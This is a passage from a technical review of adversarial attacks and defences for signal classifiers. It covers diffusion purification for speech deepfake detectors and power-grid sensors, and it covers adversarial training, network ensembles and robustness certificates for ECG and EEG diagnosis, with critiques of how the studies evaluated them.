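| Gated purification | 4.3 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

The error rate of gated purification rose about sixfold on AASIST and threefold on RawGAT-ST when the attacker knew about the defence. The attacker got past the gate by keeping the fall in score just below the threshold. The gate flagged only 33% to 34% of recordings from this adaptive attack, compared with 93% to 94% when the attacker did not know about the gate.

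Much of the advantage over DiffPure also disappeared. The adaptive tests used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings for each detector, so the remaining gaps amount to one or two recordings of each kind. On AASIST, rounding the samples more coarsely did better than either diffusion defence. But on a third detector, under a Carlini-Wagner attack not adapted to the defence, rounding had an error rate of 54.3%, compared with 21.4% for gated purification.

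A stronger attack might cause more errors, since DiffPure's accuracy on images fell much further when attackers replaced BPDA with gradients computed through every denoising step. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random runs could raise the error rates.

The gate reduced the damage to clean recordings, whose error rate on AASIST was 1.2% with no defence, 1.8% with the gate and 4.1% when DiffPure purified everything. But the light purification alone took 6 to 9 seconds per recording on a workstation graphics processor, and attacked recordings took 31 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the detector. Such delays for each short stretch of signal would be too long for live heart monitoring.

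### Purifying power-grid measurements

Sensors across an electricity grid record voltage, frequency and power many times a second, and classifiers use these measurements to recognise faults. Like a multi-lead ECG, the data consist of many related channels sampled over time. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) tests a purifier on 2,468 recordings from the western United States. Each recording contains 12 seconds of data from 41 sensors, and each sensor measures four quantities.

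The table gives the classifier's F1 score in percent.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 38.1 | 8.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0 | 83.8 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion model | 96.1 | 92.8 | 91.4 |

Singular value decomposition is a simple linear projection that keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. It recovered most of the lost performance without a generative model. The leads of an ECG also record the same heartbeats, so the method would be a sensible baseline for a 12-lead purifier.

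These attacks targeted the classifier without the purifier, so the scores are comparable only to the "detector attacked" columns in the audio table. Attacking the complete system would not have taken much computation, because the purifier uses only three denoising steps. An attacker could backpropagate through all three and average over the random noise.

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why purification should work. Suppose a clean and an altered recording differ by δ, and the defence adds the same noise to both. At a noise level where a share α of the signal's power remains, the difference shrinks to √α · δ. This step alone does not help the classifier, because the clean signal shrinks by the same factor.

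Any benefit has to come from denoising, in which the model subtracts its estimate of the noise and divides the result by √α. If the noise estimate includes the whole difference δ between the two recordings, subtracting it makes them identical. If the model treats δ as signal, the noise estimate is the same for both recordings, and dividing by √α restores the full difference. With α = 0.9, for example, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.95 and then returns to 1.

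Cheng and colleagues prove that the distance keeps falling during denoising, but only if the model's noise estimate responds to the difference in nearly the right way. In effect, the theorem assumes that the model treats most of the perturbation as noise. An attacker who knows the purifier would look for perturbations that it treats as signal, such as a plausible but false rise in an ECG's ST segment. They also measured a fall in the average distance at both stages, but again for attacks made without knowledge of the purifier.

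The defence was fast enough for most of the systems tested. The sensors produce a new measurement every 33 milliseconds. The defence took 18 milliseconds per measurement with 40 sensors and 34 milliseconds with 160, which was slightly too slow.

### Attacking the defended ECG classifier

Testing a defence with examples made for an undefended classifier can be very misleading. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, measured this effect for several defences. They used single-lead recordings from the 2017 atrial fibrillation competition and Han and colleagues' smooth attack. The table gives percentage accuracy.

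| Defence | Examples made for the undefended network | Examples made for the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3 | 82.7 |

Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large gradients during training, seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but it gave no protection when the attack targeted the defended network. Distillation also lost most of its apparent benefit under such attacks. Adversarial training lost only five percentage points, probably because the network had been trained on adversarial examples generated against it.

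The new defence, adversarial distillation, combines adversarial training with distillation. A first network trains on an equal mix of clean recordings and smooth adversarial examples. A second network then trains on clean and adversarial recordings, with the first network's predicted probabilities replacing the original labels. This improved on ordinary adversarial training by about two percentage points.

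None of these defences lowered accuracy much on clean recordings. The declines that Shao and colleagues report imply a clean accuracy of 86% to 87% for every version of the network. However, they copied recordings from the rarer classes before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of one recording could have ended up in both, which would inflate all the figures.

Their PGD attacks also took only 20 steps of size 1, so they could not change any sample by more than 20, even with a budget of 25. Accuracy stopped falling as the budget rose to 25, although an attack with a large enough budget should always succeed. More or larger steps might have lowered accuracy further.

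Noise-to-signal regularisation comes from *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which reports better robustness on two ECG data sets with little change in accuracy on clean recordings. The training penalises the ratio

(change in the class scores caused by a small perturbation) / (size of the original scores)

For example, suppose a classifier gives a recording a score of 5, and a positive score means atrial fibrillation. A perturbation that can lower the score by 2 gives a ratio of 0.4 and leaves the diagnosis unchanged. With a ratio above 1, the perturbation could reverse the diagnosis. The method may have done better than Jacobian regularisation because the latter limits the gradient without accounting for how far the score is from a change of diagnosis.

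### Groups of networks

A group of networks resists attack only if its members do not share weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the members differ by adding a training loss that grew with how accurately a linear formula could predict one network's internal features from another's.

In their earlier tests, each attack targeted one network and had to transfer to the others. For the version they published in 2024, they adapted the attacks to target every network in the group. At a budget of 50, an ordinary group's accuracy fell from 10.9% to 2.8% under PGD and from 16.2% to 3.3% under the smooth attack. The table gives the new results for the 2017 competition data, in percent.

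| Group of networks | Clean | PGD, budget 50 | Smooth attack, budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Different features | 84.4 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| Both | 80.1 | 58.6 | 62.4 |

Different features alone raised accuracy under attack by 9 to 12 percentage points, but it stayed below 16%. Added to adversarial training, they raised it by a further 3 to 5 points. How much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy depended heavily on the data. On a set of 12-lead recordings with nine classes, clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.4%. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that such large inputs need bigger networks and longer training. A hospital would probably not accept that loss of accuracy for protection against a rare attack.

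They also gave each network a different band of frequencies. This did not make the group more accurate under attack, but combined with the penalty on similar features, it led the group to mark more of its wrong answers as uncertain. Under PGD with a budget of 50, the group marked 68% of them, averaged over all thresholds, compared with 16% for an ordinary group. A clinician could review the recordings marked uncertain. An attacker who knew about the review could try to make all the networks give the same wrong answer, but these attacks were not designed to do that.

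Training several networks takes time, so Qendro and Mascolo, in *Towards Adversarial Robustness with Early Exit Ensembles*, built an ensemble inside a single network. They added small classifiers, called exits, after several layers and averaged their predictions with the network's final prediction. They tested the method on distinguishing normal from abnormal beats in ECG signals and on detecting interference from eye movements in EEG signals. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

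| Network and attack | ECG | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no attack | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary network, PGD | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| With exits, no attack | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| With exits, PGD on the final output only | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| With exits, PGD on the average of all outputs | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| With exits, strongest of the separate attacks on each output | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On the EEG task, the exits seemed to remove almost all the harm when the attacker ignored them. The strongest attack, which took the exits into account, cut the score from 0.85 to 0.48. Adding adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.82 on the EEG task and 0.94 on the ECG task, but the ECG score without an attack fell from 0.99 to 0.92.

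All the ECG beats came from one patient, so the test cannot show how well the method works on anyone else. The paper gives the budgets as 10 mV for ECG and 100 mV for EEG. The tallest wave in an ECG is only about 1 mV, and EEG signals are much smaller, so these units are probably wrong. Qendro and Mascolo did not use smooth attacks and noted that PGD can leave visible square waves, especially in EEGs.

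### Distorting the training data

Adding ordinary distortions to training data takes less computation than generating adversarial examples. The defence in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) averages the outputs of six networks. One trains on the original signals, and the other five train on signals with different random changes, such as added noise, smoothing or short stretches set to zero.

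Han tested the new defence on 128 varied public data sets, limiting each attack to changes of 0.1 per sample. The defence raised the InceptionTime network's average accuracy from 82.3% to 83.9% on clean signals and from 43.7% to 55.9% under PGD. Adversarial training reached 80.7% and 53.8%, and took more than three times as long. Under an attack designed to produce smooth perturbations, the new defence raised accuracy from 47.8% to 56.1%.

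The improvement on clean signals is plausible because averaging several networks usually reduces errors. The argument for robustness is weaker. Han reasons that a gradient computed under one random distortion will be of little use to an attacker when the defence applies another. Expectation over transformation solves this problem by averaging over many distortions, but Han does not describe an attack that used it. Accuracy under attack may therefore be lower than reported.

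### Certificates for physiological signals

None of these ECG and EEG studies computes a certificate, which would prove that no perturbation below a stated size can change the diagnosis. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, come closest because part of their classifier has a provable limit on how fast its output can change. This part consists of units that each measure the distance between their inputs x and a set of learned values w:

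u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

If no input changes by more than ε, this distance changes by at most ε, and the same is true after several layers of such units. Suppose one class leads the next by 0.3. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can lower the first score by at most 0.1 and raise the second by at most 0.1, so the predicted class stays the same.

This guarantee would cover the ECG itself if the whole classifier used these units, but Chen and colleagues put an ordinary network in front of them to extract features from the recording. That network can magnify a perturbation. If it turned a change of 0.01 in the ECG into a change of 0.5 in the features, the leading class would need a lead of more than 1 for the guarantee to hold. Without a limit on this magnification, the guarantee isn't useful for changes to the recording.

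They therefore measured robustness but did not prove it. On MIT-BIH heartbeats, adversarial training and the new design together gave 92.4% accuracy with no attack, 85.3% under PGD with a budget of 0.1, and 23.2% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Under the smooth attack with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was still 78.2%. They do not say whether the training and test beats came from different patients.

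The results on 12-lead recordings suggest that PGD missed many adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as with no attack, while another multi-step attack, which accumulates momentum across steps, reduced it to 61.3%. The PGD scores therefore overstate the classifier's robustness on these recordings.

Randomised smoothing could certify an existing ECG classifier, but long recordings would need a lot of noise. Suppose an attacker can change every sample by 10 microvolts, the usual limit in earlier ECG attacks. For a beat of 192 samples, the perturbation's L2 norm can reach 0.14 mV. If the classifier gives the same answer on 90% of noisy copies, certifying that answer requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11 mV, compared with a P wave height of 0.15 mV in the simplified heartbeat described earlier. For a 30-second recording of 9,000 samples,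 the standard deviation would have to be about 0.74 mV, close to the height of the QRS complex.

A denoiser could clean each noisy copy before classification, but it would have to recover the P wave accurately for the certificate to be useful. It is hard to predict from other signals how much accuracy the classifier would lose. When Kayhan and Yan averaged the outputs of speech detectors over noisy copies, the error rate on clean recordings rose from 1.2% to 14.4% for AASIST but only from 1.3% to 1.8% for RawGAT-ST.
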